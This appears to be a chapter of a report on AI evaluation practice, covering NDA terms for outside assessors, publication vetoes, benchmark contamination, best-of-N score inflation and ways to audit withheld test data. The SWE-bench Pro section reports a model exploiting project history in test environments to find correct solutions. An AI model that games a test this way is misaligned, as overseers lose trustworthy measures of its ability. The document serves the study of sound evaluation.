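### The clauses that matter in an NDA

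An NDA can keep a developer that pays for an enterprise tier from passing on the test items, or keep an evaluator that tests an unreleased model from revealing what it learns about the model. One engagement may need both protections. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the outside organisations that assess the company's models and prints extracts from its agreements with them. It says that OpenAI also offers zero data retention where needed, meaning the company doesn't store what the assessor sends, including any confidential test items.

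OpenAI's extracts appear to come from more than one agreement. The outside party is a "Supplier" in some passages and a "Researcher" in another, and the two have different rights.

The supplier can use confidential information only "to perform Services for OpenAI". It can use its own work for research and publication, but not commercially, so an evaluator under these terms couldn't put its findings into a paid report for other companies without further permission. In some cases the supplier keeps the rights to its work, and in others OpenAI licenses them back to it. An evaluator that writes new test items during an assessment should agree in advance on who will own them.

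The purpose clause matters just as much when the NDA protects benchmark items. Training on the items falls outside the purpose "to evaluate the company's systems", but if the purpose is "to improve the safety of the company's systems", the company can argue that training on them is allowed.

In one extract, the duty of confidentiality ends two years after OpenAI discloses the information, except for trade secrets, which stay protected for as long as they remain secret. Two years is a long time for safety findings, since the model may have many users within weeks and a successor before the period ends. But it could be too short for benchmark items. If an evaluator gave a developer items on the same terms and still used them in the third year, it would have to argue that they were trade secrets to keep them protected. It would be better to keep items confidential until the evaluator retires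 them.

**Approval of publications.** The supplier must submit any publication for OpenAI's "review and approval in writing". The researcher also needs OpenAI's approval, except for non-commercial publications about generally available versions of the technology.

Test results may remain confidential after OpenAI releases a model, because its definition of a non-public model includes versions and snapshots still unreleased when the supplier proposes to publish. OpenAI gives assessors early checkpoints, which are versions saved before training or safety work is complete, and it may release only a later version. The checkpoint results might show a dangerous behaviour that OpenAI says it has since fixed, and outsiders would want to know whether the fix worked.

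The supplier's confidential information includes "the terms and conditions of this Agreement". The terms described above are public because OpenAI chose to publish them. An assessor that signs such an agreement can't show readers which findings it was free to publish and, depending on the wording, may be unable to say who paid. The question of whether an assessor could name its funder arose over OpenAI's contract with Epoch AI for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

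The researcher's extract allows either side to disclose information when a law or court order requires it. None of the extracts has an exception for an assessor who voluntarily warns a regulator, though the full agreements may include one, and whistleblower laws may apply regardless.

### Accuracy checks and vetoes

Suppose an evaluator drafts a report that an unreleased chatbot gave unsafe household advice in 8% of its tests. The developer asks the evaluator to remove the name of an unannounced product, correct the date given for the tested version, and replace "8%" with "rarely". Removing the name protects confidential information, and correcting the date fixes an error. Replacing "8%" with "rarely" would change the finding, and a developer that could insist on that change would have a veto over the findings.

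The developer might also object that the test prompts were unrealistic. That could be a fair criticism, but it is a disagreement about method, and the evaluator could answer it by printing the developer's comment next to the result.

OpenAI says that it reviews and approves publications to ensure confidentiality and factual accuracy, which would cover the first two requests. The supplier's contract gives OpenAI more power than that. The extract requires written approval but lists no grounds for refusal and sets no deadline, so OpenAI could block a report by not replying.

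OpenAI names three assessments that it reviewed before publication: METR's report on GPT-5, Apollo Research's on o1 and Irregular's on GPT-5. All three organisations test AI models for dangerous capabilities or behaviour. Their reports are good evidence that OpenAI allows detailed outside work to be published. They can't show how often it refuses or asks for milder wording, because a blocked report would be confidential. OpenAI also summarises outside assessments in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. If an assessor thought a summary was misleading, it might need OpenAI's approval to explain why.

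Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes practice among the Forum's members, which are large AI developers. Assessors follow confidentiality agreements and receive only the minimum information they need, while developers protect intellectual property such as training data and model weights. The Forum doesn't describe any right for developers to approve what assessors publish, and it says protocols for sharing findings still need to be developed. It considers independent judgement part of an effective assessment, but an assessor could reach its conclusions independently and still be unable to publish them.

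Evaluators handle advance review differently. *IBIB* gave the vendors it ranked no notice and no chance to reply, which protected the findings from pressure but meant that no vendor could point out a mistake before publication. MLCommons circulated preliminary jailbreak results to its working group and to outside experts, and Maple and colleagues don't mention any reviewer having the power to block the results. ARC Prize, whose benchmark measures capability, promises not to withhold, edit or delay results at a sponsor's request. An evaluator can make that promise and still give the developer a fixed period to report errors and confidential details, as long as the evaluator decides what to do about them.

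## How access to test items changes scores

A developer with access to test items, whether through a licence, a leak or its own server logs, can raise its score in three ways. It can train its system on items that reappear in the official test, so that the system memorises the passing answers. It can train the system on different items of the same kind, which tunes it to the test's style and topics. Or, if the evaluator allows repeated private testing, it can test many versions of a system and publish only the best score. A scheme that prevents memorising may do nothing to prevent the other two.

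### Memorising test items

Suppose a system gives unsafe responses to 10% of prompts it hasn't seen, but never to the official items in its training data. If it trained on half of the official items, the evaluator will measure an unsafe rate of 5%. In general, the measured rate is (1 − s)p + sq, where s is the share of items the system has seen, p is its unsafe rate on unseen items and q is its unsafe rate on seen ones. If q is zero, leaking any share of the items cuts the measured rate by the same proportion. If AILuminate's public demo had really contained a tenth of the official prompts, a 10% rate could have fallen to 9%.

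The assumption that a system never fails an item it has seen is a worst case. In *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) gave four small language models extra training on benchmark material. Meta's LLaMA-2 7B first scored 43% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. After training on the test items, related training sets and the test's prompt format, it scored 96%. But the same kind of training raised its score on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, only from 13% to 38%. The 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo reached only 52% on MMLU after this training.

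Today's much larger models probably memorise more easily. Safety items may also be easier to memorise than mathematics problems, because a refusal is often enough to pass. The 2023 experiment tested only capability and does not establish either point.

The simplest defence is to give developers one set of items and test their models on another, as MLCommons and Vals AI do. If the sets don't overlap, s is zero and the evaluator measures p. A developer can still lower p by training on the items it has.

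### Tuning to similar items

Zhou and colleagues also trained the models without the test items. LLaMA-2 7B's MMLU score rose from 43% to 52% after training on MMLU's training set, and to 56% when they added the training sets of other benchmarks and the test prompts. Much of MMLU's training set comes from other question-answering benchmarks, so practice items written to match a hidden test might raise scores more.

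Some of this improvement was narrow. After training on MMLU's training set alone, the same model fell from 55% to 49% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and from 13% to 2% on GSM8k.

Tuning a model to a safety benchmark is a problem if it makes the model safer only on the test. Suppose a developer trains on AILuminate's 12,000 practice prompts and its unsafe rate on the official test falls from 10% to 4%. If its customers now also get unsafe answers 4% of the time, the benchmark has served its purpose. But AILuminate grades only first replies, so the developer might have improved those while leaving the tenth reply in a long conversation as bad as before. The official grade would be the same in either case, and the practice and official scores would still agree because both sets contain the same kind of prompt.

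An evaluator that licenses a validation set, as Vals AI does, faces a trade-off. The more closely the set matches the hidden test, the better it predicts a score, but the more a developer can raise that score by training on it. Even if the licence forbids training, the evaluator will have trouble detecting a breach.

Evaluators can look for narrow tuning by testing the system on material from a different source. For a safety benchmark, this could include long conversations, as well as harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. A system that has learned to refuse anything resembling a test item would do well on the benchmark but badly on the harmless prompts.

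Evaluators can also make tuning less rewarding by hiding how much each part of the test counts, though this would make the total score harder for buyers to interpret. Truong and colleagues describe an economic model by Ederer and others (2018) in which the person being judged knows two possible sets of weights but not which one applies. This uncertainty encourages the person to spread their effort across everything measured. The result depends on assumptions, including that the person dislikes risk and knows their own strengths better than the judge does.

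The largest study of unequal access to test data concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors send a prompt to two anonymous systems and vote for the better answer. The votes measure which answers people prefer, not which are safe. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models had together received about 30%.

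Developers get this data because the site sends visitors' prompts to the models. A developer that serves its own model can collect every prompt the model receives. A developer whose model runs on another company's servers is often limited to public data, or to requesting a fifth of the data on its own models. Testing more versions brings in more prompts. When Singh and colleagues increased the number of versions they tested from one to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

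To measure how much Arena data helps, the researchers fine-tuned a model several times with the same amount of training, replacing part of the ordinary data with Arena data. When the Arena share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefits on other tasks were limited.

Arena (formerly LMArena), the company that runs the site, objected that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and a language model as judge, so the result is weak evidence about human votes. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard scores have a 98.6% correlation with Arena scores. But that correlation, measured across many models, might not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena data. The experiment is good evidence that training on items from the same source raises scores on a related automated test, and weaker evidence that it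 raises scores on the human leaderboard.

### Publishing the best of many versions

A developer can gain from private testing without training on any items. Suppose it submits ten equally good versions of a system, whose scores differ only by chance and follow a normal distribution. The probability that all ten score less than z standard deviations above the average is Φ(z)¹⁰, where Φ(z) is the standard normal cumulative probability. This equals one half when z is 1.50, so the median best score is 1.50 standard deviations above the average. The mean best score is 1.54 standard deviations above the average for ten versions, 0.56 for two, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50.

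Larger tests leave less noise to exploit. If every version has a true unsafe rate of 10% and is tested on 1,200 items, the standard deviation of the measured rate is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,200), or 0.87 percentage points. The best of ten versions would show an unsafe rate of about 8.7% on average, compared with 9.6% on 12,000 items. These figures assume that the versions fail independently, but versions of one system tend to fail many of the same items, which reduces the advantage of picking the best one.

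Even on a large test, a system near the boundary between two grades can get the better grade by chance. On AILuminate's official test, a system with a true violation rate of 0.15% would average 18 violations and have about a 5% chance of staying below the limit of 12 for "Excellent". If its developer could run the official test on ten such versions and publish one result, the chance that at least one would qualify would be about 43%, again assuming independence.

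Using separate practice and official sets removes this advantage if the developer takes the official test only once. The developer may have picked a version that got lucky on the practice items, but that luck won't carry over to different items. Separating the sets doesn't help if the developer can take the official test repeatedly and decline to publish the bad results.

Versions usually differ in quality, so part of the gain from choosing the highest-scoring one is real. If the differences in quality and the noise have equal variance, about half of the winner's apparent lead is real on average, and that share shrinks as the noise increases.

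### The Chatbot Arena dispute

Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private models on Chatbot Arena in a single month before it released Llama 4, and that Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. Developers could test several versions at once without having to publish them all.

To measure the effect, the team submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the AI company Cohere, without telling the site's operators. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The team also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them.

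Arena replied, correctly, that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so their scores were consistent with ordinary noise. The margins were about 21 points either way, and if they are 95% intervals, two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But a developer that can publish the higher of two such scores would gain about 6 points on average from this noise.

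The two sides disagree much more about the effect of testing many versions. In one passage, Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, but in another they report about 50 points from testing 20. Arena puts the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation between versions. On Arena's scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them, and one that leads by 11 points should win about 52%.

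The best-of-N averages imply different spreads between versions, which helps explain the disagreement. Arena's 11 points imply a standard deviation of about 5 points, roughly the noise expected from 3,000 votes. The simulation's figures imply 65 or 27 points, far too much to be noise at that stage. Singh and colleagues drew their simulated versions from a range of true abilities, so their estimates probably reflect mostly real differences in quality. Arena's estimate is therefore the better guide to how much luck inflates a score. The simulation is more relevant to fairness between developers, because a developer that can test 20 versions on the Arena will choose a better model for it than a developer that can test only one.

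In a statement quoted by The Decoder, Arena calls it "a positive thing" if pre-release testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences. This is reasonable for a site that measures preferences, because the votes are close to what Arena wants developers to improve. The argument is weaker for a safety benchmark, because its prompts only stand in for the dangerous situations that matter.

Singh and colleagues also disagree with Arena about who could test privately. They call the practice undisclosed and found no private models from academic laboratories. Arena says its policy has been public since March 2024 and is open to every developer, as capacity allows. Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Many of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as they acknowledge, and Arena was defending its own product.

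Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score, including those of private versions, and limiting each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. Arena didn't agree to either, but it promised a "provisional" label for any model whose developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel. The label would stay until the released model had collected 2,000 new votes. New votes reduce the effect of luck because Arena keeps updating a model's score. A safety benchmark that tests a system once and publishes the grade would need to retest the chosen version on new items to get a similar correction.

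### What a held-out set can detect

An evaluator can check for memorising by comparing a system's score on items the developer has seen with its score on similar items held back. The 95% margin on the difference is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)), where p is the system's success rate and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of seen and unseen items. Suppose the success rate is 25%, with 250 seen items and 50 unseen ones, close to the numbers in the FrontierMath case. The margin is then about 13 percentage points. If a system scored 35% on the seen items and 25% on the unseen ones, the evaluator couldn't rule out chance as the reason for the gap.

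An evaluator would still miss a true gap equal to the margin about half the time. The last column gives the gap they would detect in four tests out of five.

| Seen items | Unseen items | 95% margin at a 25% success rate | Gap detected four times in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 50 | 13 points | 19 points |
| 250 | 250 | 8 points | 11 points |
| 731 | 858 | 4 points | 6 points |
| 12,000 | 12,000 | 1.1 points | 1.6 points |

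The smaller set limits the precision. With 50 unseen items, even an unlimited number of seen ones would leave a margin of 12 points.

Comparing a system's scores on seen items and on a large held-out set can reveal memorisation. It can also show that a version chosen for its score on the seen items owed part of that score to luck. It can't reveal tuning to the test's style, because that raises both scores. The comparison assumes that the two sets are equally difficult, which the evaluator can check with systems whose developers have had access to neither. Testing can leak the held-out items, so they may stay unseen only until the first test.

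### Score gaps in SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark from the data company Scale AI, has all the parts needed for such a comparison. It tests capability, so its scores are relevant here only for what they show about dividing a dataset. Each task gives an AI system a software project and a description of a bug or missing feature, and the system passes if its changes satisfy a set of tests. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, divide the 1,865 tasks into three sets:

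- a public set of 731 tasks from 11 open-source projects
- a commercial set of 276 tasks from 18 private codebases that Scale bought from startups
- a held-out set of 858 tasks from 12 other open-source projects, chosen to resemble the public set

Despite its name, the commercial set isn't an enterprise tier. Scale keeps the code private and publishes only the scores.

Comparing Claude Sonnet 4's headline scores of 42.7% on the public set and 9.1% on the commercial set would be misleading, because it had far more time and money for the public tasks. Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *SWE-Bench Pro*, allows most systems 250 steps with no cost limit. When Deng and colleagues limited Sonnet 4 to 50 steps and $2 per task, its public score was only 17.6%, so the limits made a bigger difference than the change of dataset.

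The table uses the cost-limited public runs, which are the closest match to the commercial runs, although Deng and colleagues don't give the commercial runs' cost limit. The margins are calculated from the numbers of tasks.

| System | Public set | Commercial set | Gap and 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 ± 5.3 |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 23.3% | 14.9% | 8.4 ± 5.2 |
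| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 ± 5.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 ± 4.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 ± 4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 ± 2.7 |

Every system did worse on the commercial set, and in three of the six rows the gap is larger than its margin of error. The true margins are wider, because tasks from the same project tend to be similarly difficult. On some public projects every system solved fewer than 10% of the tasks, while on others some systems solved more than half.

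These gaps aren't good evidence of contamination. The startups' enterprise codebases may be harder to work with, which is how Deng and colleagues explain the lower scores. Faulty tasks could also affect the comparison. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, based on an audit of the public set.

More recent systems score much higher but show similar gaps. Morph, a company that sells coding tools, copied the scores from Scale's commercial leaderboard in September 2026. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored 61.5% on the public set and 51.5% on the commercial set. GPT-5.4 scored 59.1% and 43.4%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 51.9% and 47.1%. All three ran with the same agent software, mini-swe-agent.

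GPT-5.4 lost 10.9 points more than Opus 4.6, but this is weak evidence that it had benefited more from public code. The margin of error on the difference is about 10 points, and choosing these two models after seeing that they had the largest and smallest drops exaggerates the contrast.

Systems may also have found answers during the test. Morph describes a March 2026 bug report that the test environments contained each project's full history, including the correct solution. The person who filed the report ran Opus 4.6 on 100 tasks with mini-swe-agent and found that it exploited this history 21% of the time. The software's maintainers closed the report within a week, but according to Morph, Scale hasn't said which scores came from the corrected version.

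The held-out set would test for contamination much better, because its tasks come from the same kind of project as the public ones. At a 25% success rate, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4 points. Deng and colleagues kept the set to check whether developers have overfitted to the public tasks, but they report no scores for it, and Scale Labs says the results won't appear on its public leaderboards.

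## What outsiders can check when data are withheld

Suppose an evaluator reports that a chatbot passed 912 of 1,000 safety items. An outsider could recompute the score by adding up the grades, or by regrading the stored responses under the same rule. They could rerun the test by sending the same items to the chatbot again and grading its new responses. They could rebuild the test by writing 1,000 new items from the published design and checking whether the chatbot still passes about 91% of them. Or they could judge the test's validity by asking whether the items and grading rules measure safety in the way the evaluator claims.

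A score can pass one check and fail another. If the grading rule counts every refusal as safe, recomputing the score and rerunning the benchmark will both reproduce a reported result of about 91%. Someone has to read the rule to notice that a chatbot that refuses everything would score 100%.

| What outsiders receive | Recompute the published score | Rerun the same test | Rebuild the test | Judge validity |
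|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tier: an open sample and total scores | No | Only the sample | Roughly, if the design is public | Partly, from the sample |
| Research tier: all items, responses and grades | Yes | Yes, with access to the system and the grader | Yes, if the tier includes the method for writing items | Yes |
| Enterprise tier: a separate practice or validation set | No | No, only a similar test | Roughly | Partly, but the contract may forbid publishing |
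| Held-out set: total scores only | No | No | Only from a public design | Only from the design |

A company that pays for a practice set can therefore check less of the published score than an academic with full research access. Rerunning a benchmark can be difficult even when every item is public. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, for example, reports results on the 484 of the benchmark's 500 coding tasks that Epoch has validated on its own equipment.

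### Recomputing C-SafeQA

C-SafeQA, a benchmark of harmful content in Chinese, shows how much outsiders can check just by recomputing results. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 538 prompts based on an internal safety policy and used 21 kinds of attack to create 8,877 more from them. They sent all 9,415 to four language models and published the resulting 37,660 prompt-response pairs. Each pair comes with a reference label (safe, unsafe or disputed) and the verdicts of seven automated graders.

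Anyone can recompute the main results from the counts of 30,116 safe, 7,079 unsafe and 465 disputed responses. Yang and colleagues leave out the disputed responses, which gives an overall unsafe rate of 19.0%. Counting them all as unsafe would raise it only to 20.0%. But for the attack that asks a model to encode its answer, the same change would raise the rate from 9.7% to 18.7%, because 215 of the 2,152 responses are disputed. A reader who saw only the totals couldn't tell how much that result depends on how disputed responses are counted.

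Outsiders cannot check some of the figures. Yang and colleagues report how often unsafe responses would be of practical use to a wrongdoer, but they withhold the ratings behind that figure. They also report refusal rates based on a keyword list that they call "released" in one passage and internal in another.

An outsider could partly rerun the test, since the prompts and the models' settings are public, but would have difficulty labelling the new responses. For the original labels, three language models judged each response and a fourth reviewed the cases where they disagreed. Experts then checked 20% of the unanimous cases and larger shares of the others. The instructions for these four language models and the policy they applied are private.

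Using one of the seven public graders instead could change the result substantially. About 20% of the responses to attack prompts are unsafe according to the reference labels. The error rates that Yang and colleagues report suggest that this figure would be about 7% with the grader WildGuard and about 64% with PolyGuard.

Outsiders can't rebuild the benchmark without the policy and the attack templates. Yang and colleagues withhold the templates so that nobody can use the benchmark as an attack kit, and they say the release doesn't support "independent regeneration". But the templates may not stay secret. Many of them wrap the same text around hundreds of different prompts. The resulting prompts are all public and labeled with the attack's name, so a reader could probably work out the shared text by comparing them.

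The release lets readers question the labels. In one item, the user asks for a Chinese translation of a French sentence that calls smoking one of life's pleasures and says that talk of its dangers only causes panic. The model translates it accurately, but the reference label is "unsafe" because the translation repeats a harmful message without a warning. Many people would call that a correct translation. Readers can object to the label because they can read the item, but they can't check whether the policy requires it.

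### Who finds the errors

Supporters of open benchmarks argue that publishing the items lets more people find mistakes in them. Several large corrections and audits offer a rough test of this claim, although all of them cover capability benchmarks rather than safety benchmarks.

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, is almost entirely private. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then checked the flags. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, also from Epoch AI, the organization fixed 135 problems and removed 12 in the corrected version of 12 June, a total of 42% of the original 350. Twelve of the remaining 338 problems are public.

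Digital Applied, a company whose blog covers AI products, reports in *FrontierMath v2* (2026) that all scores rose after the correction and that the rankings stayed broadly the same. If so, correct answers had been marked wrong because the answer keys were faulty. A vendor's blog is weak evidence, but one would expect scores to rise after such a correction.

SWE-bench, by contrast, has been public since 2023. It works the same way as SWE-bench Pro, and all its tasks come from open-source software. OpenAI, which didn't create the benchmark, found that some tests rejected correct fixes. It had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and in August 2024 published the 500 it considered sound as SWE-bench Verified.

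That review missed many flawed tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 82, which is 59.4% of the tasks audited and 16% of the whole benchmark. The other 362 tasks were not audited. In one flawed task, the tests call a function named get_annotation, which the task description never mentions, so a programmer who fixed the bug but chose another name would fail.

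OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, then audited that benchmark's 731 public tasks as well. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and a separate review with five engineers per task put the number at 249. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

| Benchmark | Items | Launch | Who reported the errors, and when | What followed |
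|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Public | 2023 | OpenAI, an outsider, in August 2024 | OpenAI published a filtered version |
| SWE-bench Verified | Public | August 2024 | OpenAI, its maker, in February 2026 | OpenAI stopped using it |
| FrontierMath | Nearly all private | November 2024 | Epoch AI, its maker, in May 2026 | Epoch corrected it in June 2026 |
| SWE-bench Pro, public set | Public | September 2025 | OpenAI, an outsider, in July 2026 | OpenAI withdrew its recommendation |

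These cases don't support the claim that open items are corrected sooner. The makers of FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified each took about 18 months to report widespread errors, and of the three benchmarks reviewed in 2026, only the private one got a corrected version. SWE-bench Pro's problems were reported sooner, but AI tools may be a better explanation than openness. OpenAI says models now make it much easier to find flaws in a benchmark. An evaluator can use them on private items too. Four benchmarks from two fields are too few to settle the question.

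Outsiders could find errors in SWE-bench Pro's public tasks and print examples for everyone to check. Nobody has been able to do this for the commercial and held-out sets, which Scale drew from code repositories in much the same way and which may well have the same faults. Most outsiders also have to trust Epoch that FrontierMath's old answers were wrong and the new ones are right, although OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, can see part of it.

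Openness also made the coding scores harder to interpret. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One task's tests required a setting called edit_only that its description didn't mention, and the model recalled the name from the software's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models from different companies about the tasks, and each could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some task descriptions.

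Something similar may be happening on SWE-bench Pro, where the best system passed 587 tasks (80.3%). By the agents' count, only 531 tasks are sound, so the system must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count, it must have passed at least 105. Some broken tasks have tests so lax that an incomplete fix can pass, but by either count there are too few of these to explain all those passes. The system probably guessed or remembered the unstated requirements in others. A faulty item usually lowers every score, but if it is public, it can also give an advantage to systems that have seen the answer.

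### The case for item-level results

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, a position paper from April 2026, argues that evaluators should by default publish each item along with the test conditions, responses and grades. Its accompanying archive, OpenEval, contains more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

Researchers can use such data to look for bad items. For each item, they calculate the correlation between systems' results on that item and their scores on the rest of the benchmark. A good item has a clearly positive correlation, because stronger systems pass it more often. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the correlation was 0.84 for one item but near zero or negative for others. A negative value suggests a wrong answer key or an ambiguous question.

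Another analysis in the paper casts doubt on whether a whole set of puzzles in the bAbI benchmark tests deduction, as it is supposed to. The puzzles ask questions such as what Emily the wolf is afraid of, given that wolves fear mice. The researchers grouped the items by which models tended to pass them, and found that the groups depended on the answer. One group contained all the items answered "sheep", another nearly all the "wolf" items, and a third nearly all the "mouse" and "cat" items. Some of the difference between models therefore came from which animals they tended to name, which has little to do with deduction.

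The first analysis needs only a table of passes and fails, which an evaluator could release without revealing any items. Outsiders would learn which items look suspicious, but not why. They would also miss many of the worst errors, because nearly every system fails an item whose answer key is wrong, just as it would a very hard problem. Publishing the systems' answers would help, since several strong systems giving the same "wrong" answer would be a good reason to recheck the key. The bAbI analysis also needs those answers.

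The obvious objection to publishing everything is contamination. The paper replies that developers must know the test items to filter them out of their training data, and that open records help outsiders investigate suspected cheating. This reply works for developers who want to filter, but it does little about those who don't or who train on similar items. The paper accepts held-out sets, verified access and delayed release as safeguards, so it disagrees less with supporters of private items than its title suggests.

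Publishing only the grades carries a smaller contamination risk. A developer that has logged an evaluator's prompts could match them to the published grades and learn which of its model's answers passed. The evaluator could make this harder by shuffling the items and leaving out the responses.

The paper says little about misuse, except that it limits its demand to releases that are legally and ethically feasible. Government evaluators discuss misuse in more detail. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together public bodies from nine countries and the European Union. Its *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises withholding questions and answers about weapons or cyberattacks, as well as jailbreak methods that would amount to a "step-by-step adversarial playbook". It recommends that evaluators then explain how they created and validated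 the dataset, and perhaps add artificial examples.

Withholding data is sensible for hazardous items, but it gives readers an account of the evaluator's checks instead of a way to make their own. In *Best Practice*, its own guide for evaluators who use other people's tests, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends inspecting items by hand where possible, and notes that keeping items private reduces contamination. But if an evaluator keeps its items private, nobody else can inspect them unless it offers some substitute for public release.

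### Review by approved auditors

An evaluator can show the items, responses and grades to a few auditors under a confidentiality agreement, as MLCommons does with its jailbreak benchmark. With full access, the auditors can do everything in the first table, including regrading responses and judging validity.

Outsiders wouldn't need to check every item to find a serious problem. At FrontierMath's original error rate of 42%, a random sample of 30 problems would have contained about 13 faulty ones. The resulting estimate would have been imprecise, with a 95% margin of about 18 percentage points, but more than enough to justify a full review. But a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, so checking 30 could occupy a mathematician for weeks. Checking 30 household-advice prompts would take an afternoon, although two reviewers might disagree about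 several of them.

Readers still have to trust that the auditor is competent and independent, that the evaluator supplied the real test material, and that the evaluator would have let the auditor publish unfavorable findings. A report that lists the number of items checked, how the auditor chose them, and the disagreements found is much more useful than a statement that a review took place.

### Cryptographic commitments

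A cryptographic commitment lets an evaluator prove later that it hasn't changed a secret file. Before testing, the evaluator adds a long random number to the file of items, answer keys and grading rules, and runs the result through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit string. The evaluator then publishes the string. Nobody can practically recover the items from it, and the random number prevents anyone from confirming a guess at the contents of a short file by hashing the guess. Changing one letter of the file would produce a different string, so when the evaluator releases the file and the random number, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the strings match.

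The evaluator can also hash each item separately and combine the hashes in a tree, which lets it reveal one item without the others. For a test of 12,000 items, it can prove that an item belonged to the original set by supplying 14 other hashes. After the test, a public lottery could choose 100 items for the evaluator to reveal as a spot check and then retire. If 5% of all the items had faulty answer keys, the sample would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

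C-SafeQA's release includes hashes of its files, which let users confirm that a download matches the release. Because Yang and colleagues published the hashes together with the data, the hashes can't show that the data stayed the same between the tests and publication.

A commitment doesn't show that the questions are good, that the evaluator used them in the test, or that it kept them from a favoured developer. An evaluator could also publish several commitments and later reveal the contents of whichever suited it, so it should register only one for each version of the benchmark. Committing to the responses and grades as soon as testing ends would prevent later changes to them, but readers would still have to trust the original grading.

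### Delayed release

Evaluators can also publish the items after retiring them. Vidgen and colleagues suggested a delay of about six months for MLCommons' early benchmark. If the release includes the responses and grades, outsiders can recompute the scores and judge the items. They can rerun the test only if the developer still offers the same version of the system.

Until the data are released, everyone has to take the score on trust, and a school or hospital may have been using the chatbot for a year by the time anyone finds an error. Experience with two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Verified, suggests that finding errors could take longer than the delay itself. Their tasks were public from the first day, yet errors took between 10 and 18 months to come out.

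Readers also have to trust the evaluator to release the data as promised. The evaluator may be tempted to extend the life of a profitable dataset, or to hold back a version that it knows contains embarrassing mistakes. Fixing the release date in advance and publishing a cryptographic commitment to the file would make both harder. Instructions for making weapons shouldn't be released even after a delay, because they remain dangerous once the benchmark stops using them.

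### Public design with private content

Some well-known tests, such as the SAT and NIST's face recognition tests, have private items but a public design. Outsiders can use the design to rebuild the test with their own items. If their results differ from the original results, they may not know whether the original items or their own were unusual.

Truong and colleagues describe how NIST tests face recognition software on images that vendors never see. Any vendor can submit algorithms to NIST, which runs them under the same conditions and often keeps the images secret even after the test. NIST publishes its protocols, error measures and detailed reports, including studies of differences between demographic groups. People have to trust NIST to choose suitable images and record correctly who is in them, and they do so more readily because it is a government institute with no commercial stake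 in the results.

The public can compare SAT scores with college grades, which the College Board doesn't control. The College Board's studies cover all four years of college, and colleges have their own records. The public still has to trust that the questions in each sitting are good and fair, although outside testing specialists also review them.

Neither example transfers easily to AI safety. In face recognition, two photographs either show the same person or they don't, while safety experts often disagree about whether a response is harmful. A safety benchmark also has no equivalent of college grades. The closest would be records of how often a chatbot gives harmful advice in ordinary use, which usually only its developer has. Without those records, readers can learn from a public design what the evaluator meant to measure, but they largely have to trust that the benchmark measures it.

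NIST's procedure also protects the items better because NIST runs the software itself, which an evaluator usually can't do with a commercial chatbot. Truong and colleagues note that Scale AI tries to limit the damage from leaked prompts on its private leaderboards by blocking models that may already have seen them.

### Who gets to check

In most of these schemes, the evaluator decides who can see the withheld data. An MLCommons member did the only documented outside check of MLCommons' jailbreak attacks. The AAIMES Network suggests sharing sensitive details with governments, designated evaluation networks or independent oversight bodies, but doesn't say who should designate them. An evaluator that picks its own auditors can avoid its critics without giving a reason. It could reduce suspicion of this by letting an outside body choose auditors from a list of qualified applicants, and by publishing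 how many applicants it turned down and why.

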